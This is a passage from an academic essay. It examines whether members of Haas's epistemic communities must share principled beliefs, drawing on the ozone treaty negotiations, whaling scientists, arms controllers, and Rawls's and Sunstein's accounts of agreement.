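The ozone layer is gas spread thinly high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened it. CFCs were used in spray cans and refrigerators, and manufacturers liked them because they hardly react with anything. According to the Rowland-Molina hypothesis, this stability makes them dangerous because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere,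 where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there would start a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades.

Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee in 2005 that there had been little evidence in the mid-1980s that CFCs were destroying ozone (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level were falling. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and most scientists treated it as an anomaly that might have natural causes. About two dozen countries nevertheless signed the Montreal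 Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by half. Firm evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone came six months later.

### The members Haas named

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes an epistemic community of "atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers" that pressed for controls. The paper draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. A UCLouvain teaching handout, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, summarizes Haas's account of the community's membership.

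| Institution | Members |
|---|---|
| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, executive director and microbiologist; Peter Usher, meteorologist |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Lee Thomas, administrator; officials from the offices for air programmes and international activities |
| US State Department | John Negroponte, assistant secretary; Richard Benedick, deputy assistant secretary |
| University of California at Irvine | Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists |
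| University of Michigan | Ralph Cicerone, physicist |
| Harvard University | Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy, atmospheric physicists |
| NASA | Richard Stolarski, physicist; Robert Watson, atmospheric physicist |
| Max Planck Institute for Chemistry | Paul Crutzen, meteorologist |
| British Antarctic Survey | Joseph Farman, atmospheric physicist |

Nine of the fourteen people named were researchers. The other five worked for governments or the United Nations. Of these, Tolba and Usher had scientific training, and Benedick was an economist with a doctorate from Harvard Business School. It isn't obvious that Thomas or Negroponte had the recognised expertise that Haas's definition requires. Haas presumably counted them because they relied on the chemists' conclusions and pushed for the same controls. A common value would be less surprising among nine atmospheric researchers than among a group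 that also included diplomats and the head of a regulatory agency.

### Acting before proof

*Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (Dunlop, 2000) summarises the article in which Haas describes the experts' reasoning (p. 200). The experts committed themselves to the unconfirmed Rowland-Molina hypothesis and, because they firmly agreed on it, urged decision makers and the public to accept it. They also stressed that damage done while the United States waited for proof of depletion could be irreversible.

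This argument depends on how long CFCs last. They rise slowly and may stay in the stratosphere for decades, or in some forms for more than a century. By the time instruments detect a loss of ozone, the CFCs that will cause further losses are already in the air, and ending production won't remove them. This is a causal belief, while the judgement that governments should not run such a risk merely to avoid the cost of replacing CFCs is a value.

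Someone could accept the chemistry as a serious possibility and still reject that judgement. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes*, a study of how experts influence environmental treaties, describes the position of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. In 1975 the company took a full page in the *New York Times* to promise that it would stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. The industry's slogan was that CFCs were innocent until proven guilty. Cicerone answered that the models could be wrong in either direction. If they were off by a factor of two, the problem might be half as big as they predicted or twice as big. As Grundmann points out, no purely scientific method could settle whether this uncertainty was a reason to regulate or to wait.

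As far as the evidence shows, the experts shared a belief that the environment deserves protection and that governments should restrict a chemical on a reasonable expectation of harm if waiting for certainty might make the harm irreversible. This position is narrower than a wish to improve human welfare. It is also narrower than environmentalism, since a person can care deeply about forests and rivers and still want firm evidence before banning a useful product.

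James Lovelock, the independent scientist who designed the equipment that first detected CFCs in the stratosphere, opposed regulation early on. He later told Grundmann that Rowland had been "missionary" about the danger and that he would have preferred a more objective treatment, but added that Rowland was probably right. However, Lovelock had assumed that CFCs were harmless, so his opposition doesn't show that he rejected the rule about proof.

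In 1988 a scientist attached to a non-governmental organisation told Haas that the opponents of controls were "Martians" with "a different standard of values", an explanation based on their principled beliefs. Haas reports the remark in a note to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, but he attributes the tension with these opponents to their understanding of causes, because he thinks they could not grasp the complexity of the research. Both explanations may be partly right.

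### Chemists and diplomats

When a congressional subcommittee asked Rowland to rank economic and ecological concerns, he said that economic disruption deserved "minimal weight" and possible harm to the environment the maximum. Molina spoke more of a scientist's duty. Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* quotes a lecture in 2000 in which Molina asked whether it was enough for a scientist who had found an environmental danger to publish a paper, or whether he was also responsible for seeing that somebody acted on it. Tolba appealed to fairness between generations. In 1982 he told governments that if the theory proved true, they would be leaving the extra ultraviolet light to people not yet born.

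An unnamed American scientist whom Grundmann interviewed in 1995 compared controls to fire insurance, which people buy without predicting a fire. He was not a campaigner, and for some time he had argued against the view that human activity caused the ozone hole. Thinking in terms of insurance does not require putting nature above the economy, because a prudent business owner who cared only about money would also buy a policy if the premium was low enough.

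Benedick's reasons are closest to the insurance argument. In *Richard Elliott Benedick* (2017), an oral history recorded in 1999 and 2000, he says that decisions of this kind involve "balancing long-term risks against short-term costs". In his Senate testimony he calls the Montreal Protocol "an expression of faith in the market system", because companies could now expect to profit from research into substitutes. He also lists what ozone protects, including human health, farming, fisheries and biodiversity, but unlike Rowland, he doesn't rank these above economic costs.

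Rowland and Benedick could agree on the rule about proof and still disagree about what would outweigh it. If substitutes for CFCs had threatened to ruin several industries, Benedick might have decided against controls, whereas Rowland had told Congress to give such losses little weight. These are inferences from a few remarks. Rowland was answering a politician's question, and Benedick was looking back on a success more than a decade later. Maxwell (1997) complained that the participants had oversimplified the causes of the phase-out, and that the diplomats had credited it to a new global environmental consciousness.

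Benedick came to work on ozone by accident rather than out of conviction. Conservatives forced him out of his post as the State Department's coordinator for population policy in 1984. His superior then gave him the environment job as a stopgap, and he kept it largely because two political candidates had blocked each other. Only later did he call it a turning point in his life. In 2005 he said that the scientists had also come to share a "mutual concern" for the ozone layer through their research. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to choose projects that matched their values, but on this account the shared value grew at least partly out of the work.

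The beliefs of Negroponte and Thomas are harder to determine. According to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), Negroponte urged Secretary of State George Shultz to write to Attorney General Edwin Meese in 1987, when other departments were trying to weaken the American position. In the letter, Shultz warned of an "embarrassing loss of international credibility" and of controls that would apply only to the United States. The State Department expected that without a treaty the courts would force the EPA to restrict American companies while foreign competitors carried on. These reasons concern the national interest, but the letter was meant to persuade Meese, and Shultz or Negroponte may have had moral reasons that they left out.

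In 1977 Congress authorised the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. The law therefore already contained the experts' rule about proof. Thomas's support for controls does not show whether he believed in that rule or was only following his legal duty.

### Scientists and the chemical industry

Scientists who worked for CFC producers had a reason to doubt the hypothesis, and those who stood by the chemistry did so against their employers' commercial interest. Haas's account of epistemic communities gives reason to expect such independence, but that independence depends more on causal beliefs and notions of validity than on principled beliefs. A DuPont chemist could report that chlorine destroys ozone and still think the company was right to wait for measurements. DuPont had even given him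 some protection by stating publicly, in a 1975 advertisement, that evidence would decide the matter.

Scientists outside the industry met with hostility. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American campaign group, recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that the other side hired people to investigate Rowland and Molina. Yet the industry also paid for research that might hurt it. Benedick testified that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole in 1985, and that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made up the shortfall. The companies wanted to know whether controls were necessary, though they hoped they were not.

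Russell Peterson was one of the few people from the industry who plainly accepted the rule about proof. He had worked at DuPont as a chemist for 26 years before he became chair of the US Council on Environmental Quality, a government advisory body. Morris quotes the case he made for banning CFC sprays in 1976, when DuPont no longer paid his salary: "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

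### Framing and political conditions

Karen Litfin doubted that scientific consensus could explain the treaty. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argued that students of epistemic communities nearly ignore how "scientific information simply rationalises or reinforces existing political conflicts" (quoted in Dunlop). According to a review of the book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, Litfin treats knowledge and power as acting on each other and puts the framing and interpretation of the science at the centre of her account.

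Much of the history supports her. European governments could read the same journals as the Americans, but they took uncertainty as a reason to delay. They relied heavily on data from their own chemical companies, and Benedick says the American side once came across an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. The words used to describe ozone loss also mattered. Until 1985 people had worried about a "thinning" of the ozone layer, perhaps by 10 or 20 percent over a century. Grundmann argues that "hole" suggested something far more dramatic, like a punctured balloon, and that the Antarctic discovery influenced the Montreal talks though it was not officially on the agenda.

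Domestic politics also helped. President Reagan approved the State Department's positions in June 1987 over the objections of several cabinet members. The National Security Archive notes that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had left conservatives in his administration unusually weak that month. The same scientific evidence might have had less effect a year earlier.

Haas can partly answer the criticism, because he too treated expert advice as interpretation, and *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* gives power a large role. The experts gained influence by persuading individuals and by capturing the channels through which governments made decisions. Once they had changed the positions of the United States and DuPont, other governments and firms faced a different situation. Dunlop nevertheless accepts much of the criticism. She calls Litfin's book a rare and successful test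 of Haas's concept and agrees that he may overstate what experts can achieve through consensus alone.

Litfin's objection weakens Haas's claims about influence more than his claims about values. Anyone who presented incomplete evidence as a reason to act was already applying the experts' shared value that action should not wait for proof. If governments' use of the science depended on how it was framed, that value may have mattered even more than the experts' chemistry. But legislators and campaigners framed the evidence in the same way, so it is hard to credit the experts alone with the result.

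### Toke and Dunlop on environmental groups

David Toke made a related criticism in the journal *Politics* in 1999. He thought Haas gave experts too much credit for changing governments' views, and interest groups and social movements too little. His examples included the ozone study. He blamed positivism, by which he seems to have meant the belief that scientists can discover the plain truth about the world and tell governments what it is. On that view, environmental groups can only repeat what the experts have found.

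Dunlop replied that Toke had misread Haas. In her reading, Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from campaigners by how each would respond to contrary evidence, without ranking one above the other. He also calls expert consensus temporary and expects new findings to overturn it, so he does not treat it as final truth. Her main example is the ozone case, because the experts there promoted a hypothesis they agreed on but could not yet prove.

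She conceded the rest of Toke's point. She thought Haas could not explain how experts and other groups affect each other, both because of how he had built the concept and because too few case studies had tested it. She drew on James Sebenius, a critic in the 1992 special issue, who argued that experts with shared beliefs still have to bargain with outsiders to build a "winning coalition".

The ozone campaign seems to have worked in this way. American consumers boycotted CFC sprays in 1975, after Rowland and Molina had called for a ban on them. In 1981 Molina and Alan Miller, a lawyer at NRDC, testified to the same Senate committee. The EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public, and NRDC sued when the agency failed to act on that finding under Reagan. NRDC has an incentive to overstate its role, but the lawsuit helps to explain why the State Department feared that courts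 would impose controls on American companies alone. Campaigners therefore seem to have helped create one of the strongest arguments Shultz could put to a sceptical cabinet.

Miller told the senators that they would have to decide despite scientific uncertainty and that waiting ten years would have serious consequences. Haas attributes nearly the same argument to the experts. Campaigners therefore shared the value that united the chemists and diplomats, so that value can't have made the experts a distinct group.

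### How specific the value was, and why people held it

The ozone experts' principle was specific enough to exclude people who understood the issue well. It excluded a manager who would stop production only on firm evidence, and governments that preferred an uncertain future harm to a certain present cost. Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". His complaint was about who should pay, and he could have made it while accepting the chemistry.

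The principle was less specific about cost. In 1992 governments adopted a general version of it in the Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development. Under the declaration, states should not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Benedick's approach would need a qualification like "cost-effective", while Rowland's answer to Congress suggests he would have interpreted that qualification very loosely.

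The members' recorded reasons also differ. Rowland put the environment first, Tolba appealed to future generations and Benedick weighed risks against costs. Their deeper convictions may have been more alike, but there is no evidence of this in the record. Haas placed all three in one community, which suggests that he did not require them to hold the principle for the same reasons, though he may never have compared their reasons.

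The ozone experts' differences in values were unlikely to lead them to different advice. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical of regulation, estimated in 1987 that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. At that ratio, an economist who gave full weight to the costs and a chemist who gave them hardly any would both recommend controls. If the costs and benefits had been nearly equal, Rowland and Benedick might well have given opposite advice, and Haas would have had to decide whether they still belonged to the same epistemic community.

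## How much agreement the criterion demands

Rowland, Tolba and Benedick had different reasons, so whether they shared a principled belief depends on how much agreement the criterion requires. Haas's text allows three readings, each of which needs an exact definition before anyone can test it on real groups.

On the *strict reading*, every member accepts the same principle about the issue, and they all share at least one moral, religious or political ground for it, though each may have other grounds too. On the *middle reading*, every member accepts the same principle and treats it as a moral reason to act, but their grounds may differ. An official who applies the principle only because her job requires it satisfies neither reading. On the *weak reading*, every member need only want to improve human welfare.

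A group that passes the strict test also passes the middle one, but it could still fail the weak one, which is only about human welfare. For example, some biologists might want to protect whales for the whales' sake and care little whether people benefit. They would share a principle about whaling and the reason for it, without sharing a wish to improve human lives.

### Ten specialists in lead

Suppose ten specialists advise a city on the lead in its water. They agree about where the lead comes from, what it does and how to measure it. They also accept that a city must not save money by letting its tap water damage children's brains.

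Their reasons differ. Four of them think morality is about making lives go better, and that brain damage makes lives go much worse. Three believe every child has a right not to be poisoned, whatever others would gain from it. The other three are religious and believe God has placed children in adults' care.

Seven of the ten also accept a stronger principle, that the city must replace every lead pipe even if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. They are the six who appeal to rights or religion and one of the four who want lives to go better. She thinks that officials who are allowed to cite cost as an excuse will always do so, so a rule without exceptions protects more children in the end.

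| | Principle that all ten accept | Stronger principle that seven accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict reading** | Separate groups of four, three and three | Separate groups of three and three, and one person alone |
| **Middle reading** | One community of ten | One community of seven |
| **Weak reading** | One community of ten | One community of ten |

The weak reading doesn't depend on either principle, so its result is the same in both columns. It would also admit an eleventh specialist who accepts the science and wants people to live well but thinks the city may tolerate slight brain damage to keep water bills low.

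The difference between seven and ten could matter a great deal to the city. Say that 9,000 of its lead pipes cost $5,000 each to replace, or $45 million. Another 300 run under a motorway and cost $200,000 each, or $60 million. All ten specialists would advise replacing the 9,000. Seven would want the other 300 replaced too, while three would rather give those households filters and spend the rest of the money on safer road crossings. A mayor who asked only about the 9,000 would not learn that her advisers disagreed about the other 300.

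Haas doesn't say how many dissenters a community can have before its members no longer share a belief. Counting dissenters could mislead anyway. In her handbook chapter, Dunlop cites a study by van Waarden and Drahos (2002) of an epistemic community of legal scholars, in which some members' opinions counted for more than others'. If the three who reject the stronger principle ran the city's main laboratory, officials might well assume that the whole community rejected it.

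### Why a wish to do good is too little

Haas's contrast between epistemic communities and professions counts against the weak reading, because professions also aim to serve people. Many doctors sincerely want to help people, which weakens the reply a defender of that reading could make, that a profession has this aim only in its code of conduct while members of an epistemic community really hold it. If sincerity were the only difference, a hospital's dedicated surgeons would form an epistemic community and its cynical ones would not, even if they all gave the same advice about the same operations.

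The best evidence for the weak reading comes from another case in the 1992 issue, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's study of trade in services, such as banking and telecommunications. Cross (2013) writes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that governments were used to protecting their own industries and did not discuss services as a form of trade. A group of experts persuaded them to include services in the world trade talks by arguing that liberalisation would benefit the public good across the board. Haas counts these experts as a full epistemic community, yet the only value Cross mentions them holding is concern for the public good.

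The services experts may have shared a narrower principle, perhaps that no industry deserves protection at the public's expense. Opening a market tends to lower prices for customers and hurt the local firms that used to charge them more. An economist could accept every forecast of lower prices and still believe that a government owes more to the workers in those firms than to their customers. The services experts presumably rejected that view. If they shared no such principle, the weak reading describes them better than the middle one.

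### The arms controllers' factions

The strict reading may exclude some groups that Haas himself called epistemic communities, because their members held a shared principle on different grounds. The ozone experts seem to be one such group, at least judging by their recorded reasons.

Adler's nuclear arms controllers are another likely example. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he suggests that they were really "an aggregation of several factions" that shared common ground against rival thinkers and policies. He offers this as evidence of how much coherence an epistemic community needs, which is apparently not much.

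Adler's finding of factions among the arms controllers makes it less likely that they shared a whole moral outlook, but it doesn't prove that their moral grounds differed, because factions can form over things besides values. Two strategists might agree entirely about why nuclear war would be wrong but disagree about whether the Soviet Union would cheat on a treaty. The finding also fits poorly with Adler's own definition, which requires shared "consummatory values", things people want for their own sake. The factions could most easily have shared such a value if it was very broad, like the survival of both countries.

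Common opponents can make a group look more united than it is. One arms controller might oppose missile defences because she expects the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, while her colleague opposes them because he thinks the government owes the money to the poor. Both will argue against the general who wants the defences, but they share no principle about nuclear weapons, so they would fail both the middle test and the strict one.

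The arms controllers probably had more in common than that. Their principle might have been that the United States should accept limits on its own weapons if doing so makes nuclear war less likely. This is a reconstruction, but it's the sort of belief the middle reading requires. A strategist who thought his country was entitled to superiority would reject it, and so would a pacifist who thought keeping any nuclear weapons was wrong.

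Dunlop reports that Mitchell and colleagues (2007) surveyed nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union and found that their policy preferences depended partly on their left-right politics and their country. If colleagues in one field differ in this way, the strict reading may leave few sizeable epistemic communities. The survey also gives reason for caution about the middle reading, because scientists who share a principle may still give different advice if their politics differ.

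Haas listed the issue's five epistemic communities in the same article that defines the term, so it seems more natural to use them as a guide to what he meant than to conclude that he was wrong about most of them. Someone who prefers the strict reading could still accept excluding most of them and say that Haas applied his own definition loosely.

### Whale scientists between two camps

The middle reading fits the arms controllers, but it needs an account of how specific a principle has to be. The scientists who advised the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, are a useful case because some people pushed for more hunting than the scientists did, and others pushed for less.

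M. J. Peterson found in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992) that the cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards. Yet the cetologists always had enough influence to narrow the options, helping to prevent the heaviest hunting in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective policies later.

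A group that resisted both extremes presumably had its own standard, perhaps that people may hunt whales, but no faster than the whales can replace themselves. Fisheries scientists call the largest catch that meets this standard the maximum sustainable yield. If a stock of 40,000 whales grows by 2 percent a year, for example, hunters can take 800 a year without reducing it.

All three groups could accept that calculation and still want different catches. A manager might want 2,000 whales this year, while prices are good. According to a source that Peterson cites, whalers who sold both the meat and the oil earned an average of $11,250 per blue whale between 1950 and 1963. An environmentalist might want no catch at all. The cetologists' figure of 800 follows from the biology only for someone who already accepts that hunting is permissible and that exhausting the stock is not.

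The case also suggests that causal knowledge may not have been what first united these scientists. Peterson quotes John Gulland, a senior expert on fisheries management, who recalled that in 1955 there were "virtually no quantitative studies" of whale stocks and that the scientists at the commission's meetings had little if any quantitative expertise. If they were already restraining the industry by then, they did so without the calculations that later supported their advice. They may have relied on a shared value, or just on the rough knowledge that hunters had emptied other seas of whales.

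Two conditions on a principle would make the middle reading usable, although Haas states neither. First, a competent person could accept the group's causal beliefs and still reject the principle. "We should be careful with whales" would fail this test, since the manager and the environmentalist could both say it. Second, the principle and the causal beliefs together settle the main choices the group advises on. The cetologists' standard meets both conditions if the question is how many whales to take, but it does not settle whether a harpoon that kills slowly is acceptable.

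If a principle had to settle every choice, hardly any group would pass, so the second condition ties the verdict to a particular policy question. The ten lead specialists share a sufficient principle for the 9,000 cheap pipes but not for the 300 expensive ones. Haas defined the policy enterprise by reference to a set of problems, and experts can easily agree about some of these and not others. The verdict can therefore change with the question, though this may seem odd because people don't usually join and leave a community when the subject of a meeting changes.

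### Bankers and economists

Haas calls two groups studied in the 1992 issue only "epistemic-like": the bank regulators in Ethan Kapstein's article and the post-war economists in Ikenberry's. If he didn't call them epistemic communities because their members lacked common values, these cases would help show how much agreement on values he required. Haas says both articles discuss factors that set these groups apart from epistemic communities, but he doesn't name the factors in his introduction.

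His contrast with bureaucracies suggests one explanation for the regulators. He thinks normative objectives make the members of an epistemic community more than "policy entrepreneurs", people who simply promote a policy. Bank regulators, whose job is to keep banks sound, could agree on a common rule because each needed one to do that job, even if none of them saw it as a moral question. They would then fail both the strict and the middle tests. This is only an inference, however, and the ozone community also included officials with a legal duty to act.

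Values are a less likely explanation for the economists, since Haas allows that Keynesians may form an epistemic community, and the lesson he draws from this case is about politics. He may have used "epistemic-like" loosely, for any influential experts whom nobody had yet checked against all four elements. In a footnote he lists earlier studies of "epistemic-like" communities, including one of Keynesian responses to the Great Depression and his own book on the Mediterranean, although twelve pages later he calls the ecologists there an epistemic community.

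Later writers have mostly ignored the distinction. Cross describes Ikenberry's economists as an influential epistemic community and adds the central bankers to her list. She even includes "whalers" and "environmentalists", whom Haas and Peterson treat as an interest group and a lobby. So the bankers and economists are poor evidence for any of the three readings.

### What later scholars put first

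Dunlop thinks that causal beliefs and notions of validity set Haas's communities apart, and argues that a community without them would lose its authority as an adviser. She complains that Haas never works out what this means for the other two elements, principled beliefs and the policy enterprise, which she calls "bridesmaid features".

She does give values a role. She reads Haas as saying that experts' motives come from their causal and principled beliefs together, while their political power comes from being able to turn agreed knowledge into policy. For example, a city listens to the specialists on lead because of what they know, but they went to city hall because they care about what lead does to children. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves open how similar the experts' principled beliefs have to be.

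Some of the research in Dunlop's handbook chapter tests whether causal beliefs are enough to tell communities apart. Jeremy Youde found two rival groups of experts in South Africa with fundamentally different understandings of AIDS, so causal beliefs are enough to distinguish those groups. Dunlop's own studies of growth hormones and of rbST, a product for raising milk yields, are harder to classify. European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and they may have disagreed about what it showed, which would be a difference in causal beliefs. But if they disagreed only about how much risk a consumer should have to accept, only their principled beliefs would distinguish the two communities.

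Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink give values an even smaller role in epistemic communities. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a book about international campaigns, they sort networks by what chiefly motivates their members. Members of epistemic communities are motivated by shared causal ideas, and members of advocacy networks, such as those that campaign for human rights, by shared principled ones. Cross similarly argues that advocacy networks rely on values that come from idealism, whereas an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, or officials will stop accepting its authority.

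A causal idea doesn't motivate anyone by itself, which is a problem for this division. A chemist who learns that CFCs destroy ozone has a reason to press for a ban only if she minds the consequences. A sunscreen manufacturer might welcome them because they could increase sales. The division works best if the missing value is so common that nobody needs to mention it, as the weak reading supposes. Cross herself says that epistemic communities ultimately seek to "benefit human welfare", a phrase she takes from Adler.

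Her main proposal, however, is to treat epistemic communities as more or less cohesive, rather than as either existing or not. She expects the more cohesive ones to have more influence. The ten lead specialists, for example, form 45 possible pairs. Every pair shares the weaker principle, but only 12 share a ground: six among the four who want lives to go better, and three in each of the other two groups. A researcher could report that the specialists are united on the principle and divided on the grounds, without deciding whether they qualify as an epistemic community.

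Cross is more interested in how members train and persuade one another than in their moral views, and she doesn't count pairs. She makes professionalism the central attribute of an epistemic community. In her account, strong social ties can help a group overcome substantive disagreements, and a cohesive group ends up with a shared worldview. That makes the worldview a result of working together rather than a condition of joining. Benedick recalls that concern for the ozone layer grew out of joint research, which fits this account quite well.

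Professionalism is an awkward basis for cohesion if we want to keep Haas's distinction between epistemic communities and professions. It doesn't guarantee cohesion either, since Cross notes that historians have found lawyers, engineers and doctors divided among themselves. A scale of cohesion also needs a lower limit, because ten experts who agree about nothing are not even a weak epistemic community. Cross's hypothesis about influence doesn't set a minimum level of moral agreement for a group to count as one.

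Paul Sabatier's theory of advocacy coalitions is more useful for working out which beliefs must match. These coalitions are alliances that may include officials and campaigners as well as researchers. Sabatier sorted beliefs into three layers. *Deep core* beliefs are general convictions that a person brings to every issue, such as those about freedom or equality. *Policy core* beliefs are the values and causal judgements a person applies to one field of policy. *Secondary* beliefs concern details such as the size of a budget. Sabatier expected people to change secondary beliefs most easily and deep core beliefs hardly ever, and he thought a shared policy core held a coalition together.

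In these terms, the strict reading requires experts to share at least part of their deep core, while the middle reading requires only the moral part of the policy core. Sabatier's coalitions therefore support the idea that people can work together for years without agreeing about everything that matters to them. But his layers do not settle how specific a principle must be. Three of the lead specialists might call the last 300 pipes a detail of the budget, which would make the disagreement secondary, but the other seven would say it concerns their central beliefs.

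Dunlop points out that Haas, unlike Sabatier, never says which beliefs are the deep core of a community. Haas and Adler did write that a community may add ideas to its core beliefs as its influence grows. Raymond Hopkins's study of food aid, in the 1992 issue, also traces changes in the experts' beliefs and links them to reforms. So a community can apparently survive some changes in its beliefs, but it is unclear whether it could survive a change in its moral principle.

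### Whether shared values make experts into advocates

If the members of an epistemic community must share values, a critic may ask why a government should trust them more than it trusts a campaign group. The specialists on lead want the city to replace its pipes, and presumably hope the evidence supports doing so. This worry is mild on the weak reading, because few people would object to an adviser who wishes people well. It is more serious on the other two readings, which require a belief that may already favour one policy over another.

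In a passage of his 1990 book that Dunlop quotes, Haas answers by predicting that experts would "retract their advice or suspend judgement" if their causal beliefs failed.

If a better study found that lead from pipes passes through children's bodies without reaching the brain, the specialists would still believe that a city must not damage children's brains to save money, but that belief would no longer be a reason to replace the pipes. A resident who had joined their campaign because she thinks the public should own the water company would look for another complaint. She and the specialists all have values, but only the specialists' advice depends on a causal claim that evidence can refute.

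That is how experts ought to behave, but another passage in Haas's article suggests that they may not always do so. He writes that members' institutional ties and informal networks strengthen their commitments and "inhibit them from subsequently recanting the beliefs" they share. He presents this as a source of solidarity, which may help them resist a minister who wants different advice. But a scientist who would be embarrassed to recant in front of her friends will feel the same embarrassment when the data contradict her beliefs.

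The ozone experts believed that governments should act before there was proof, so if a result cast doubt on the chemistry, they could say that doubt was no reason to wait. They would presumably have withdrawn their advice if someone had refuted the chemistry, but weaker evidence against it, which might have led other experts to suspend judgement, could have left their advice unchanged. Later measurements supported them, so nobody found out how much contrary evidence would have made them withdraw it.

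The whaling case comes closer to a test. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) credits better scientific advice with moving the commission from a "whaling club" towards conservation, then describes how the environmental movement "hijacked" it and made it protectionist. "Hijacked" is a partisan word, but Peterson's study also found that the cetologists restrained the most protective policies. This suggests that they did not simply adopt the environmentalists' aims once those became popular, though Dunlop thinks some cetologists may have deliberately formed a coalition with the environmentalists in the 1970s.

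Resisting a ban differs from withdrawing advice, though, because the cetologists could resist without giving up any causal belief. The history of the maximum sustainable yield is a better comparison. In 1977 the fisheries scientist Peter Larkin published "An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustainable Yield", which *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* cites in its discussion of older and newer models. Cetologists continued to influence the commission after that, and they seem to have revised their methods and kept advising. This response is milder than the withdrawal Haas predicted, but it still differs from a campaign that makes the same demand regardless of the models' results.

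## Whether agreement for different reasons counts as shared belief

On the middle reading, experts share a principled belief if they accept the same principle, even if their reasons differ. One might object that people with different reasons don't really agree and only happen to want the same thing for now. Political philosophers have discussed a similar worry about citizens, who have to live under the same laws without sharing a religion, and legal scholars have discussed it about judges.

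### Three forms of agreement

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) observed that free people will continue to hold many different moral and religious doctrines, and that a government could make everyone accept a single doctrine only by oppression. He therefore looked for principles of justice, covering only a society's main institutions, that people with opposed doctrines could all endorse. They reach an *overlapping consensus* when each person endorses the principles for moral reasons drawn from their own doctrine.

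Rawls's model case involves three views. A religious citizen supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a general ideal of how people should live. A third person has no wider doctrine, but supports them because she thinks political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. He compares the principles they share to theorems that follow from different premises.

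A *modus vivendi* is a truce that lasts as long as the balance of power does. Rawls's typical example is a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, and each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if that changes. Rawls thought sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could have accepted toleration only as a *modus vivendi*. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

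Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by what would happen if the balance of power changed. In an overlapping consensus, people would still support the principle if their own side became strong enough to ignore it.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on who should win a case and on a narrow reason for it, without addressing the deeper theory. They have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues whose moral outlook they may not share. Two judges can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that a particular driver broke it without having much of a theory of punishment. Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he added that when judges find they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

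He also used the term for agreement on a general principle among people who dispute what it requires. Many people favour racial equality, for example, but disagree about affirmative action. Others may agree on a mid-level principle but dispute both its basis and its applications. Lawyers may accept that a government can restrict speech only if there is a "clear and present danger", but disagree about why, and about whether the principle permits a ban on a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan.

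| | What people agree on | Why they accept it | What would end the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlapping consensus** | Moral principles | Each person's own moral reasons | A change in people's moral views |
| **Modus vivendi** | Terms of a truce | Each side's interests | A shift in power |
| **Incompletely theorized agreement** | Usually a decision and a narrow reason for it | Different theories, or none | A case in which the theories point to different decisions |

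Sunstein thought his idea was related to Rawls's but "far from the same". He was mainly concerned with people who disagree about general principles but agree about cases, and Rawls with people who do the opposite.

The middle reading of Haas resembles an overlapping consensus on a narrower subject. A modus vivendi would not satisfy this reading, because people who support a rule only out of self-interest have no principled belief in it. An incompletely theorized agreement may or may not satisfy it. Two officials who vote to close a polluting factory might share the principle that nobody may poison a river for profit, or one of them might just want the site for housing.

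Rawls also thought that agreement on principles is useless unless people agree on how to assess evidence, because otherwise they could not settle what the principles require. Haas makes agreement on how to assess evidence a separate criterion, which he calls shared notions of validity, so an overlapping consensus on principles could supply only an epistemic community's principled beliefs.

### Agreeing on rights without asking why

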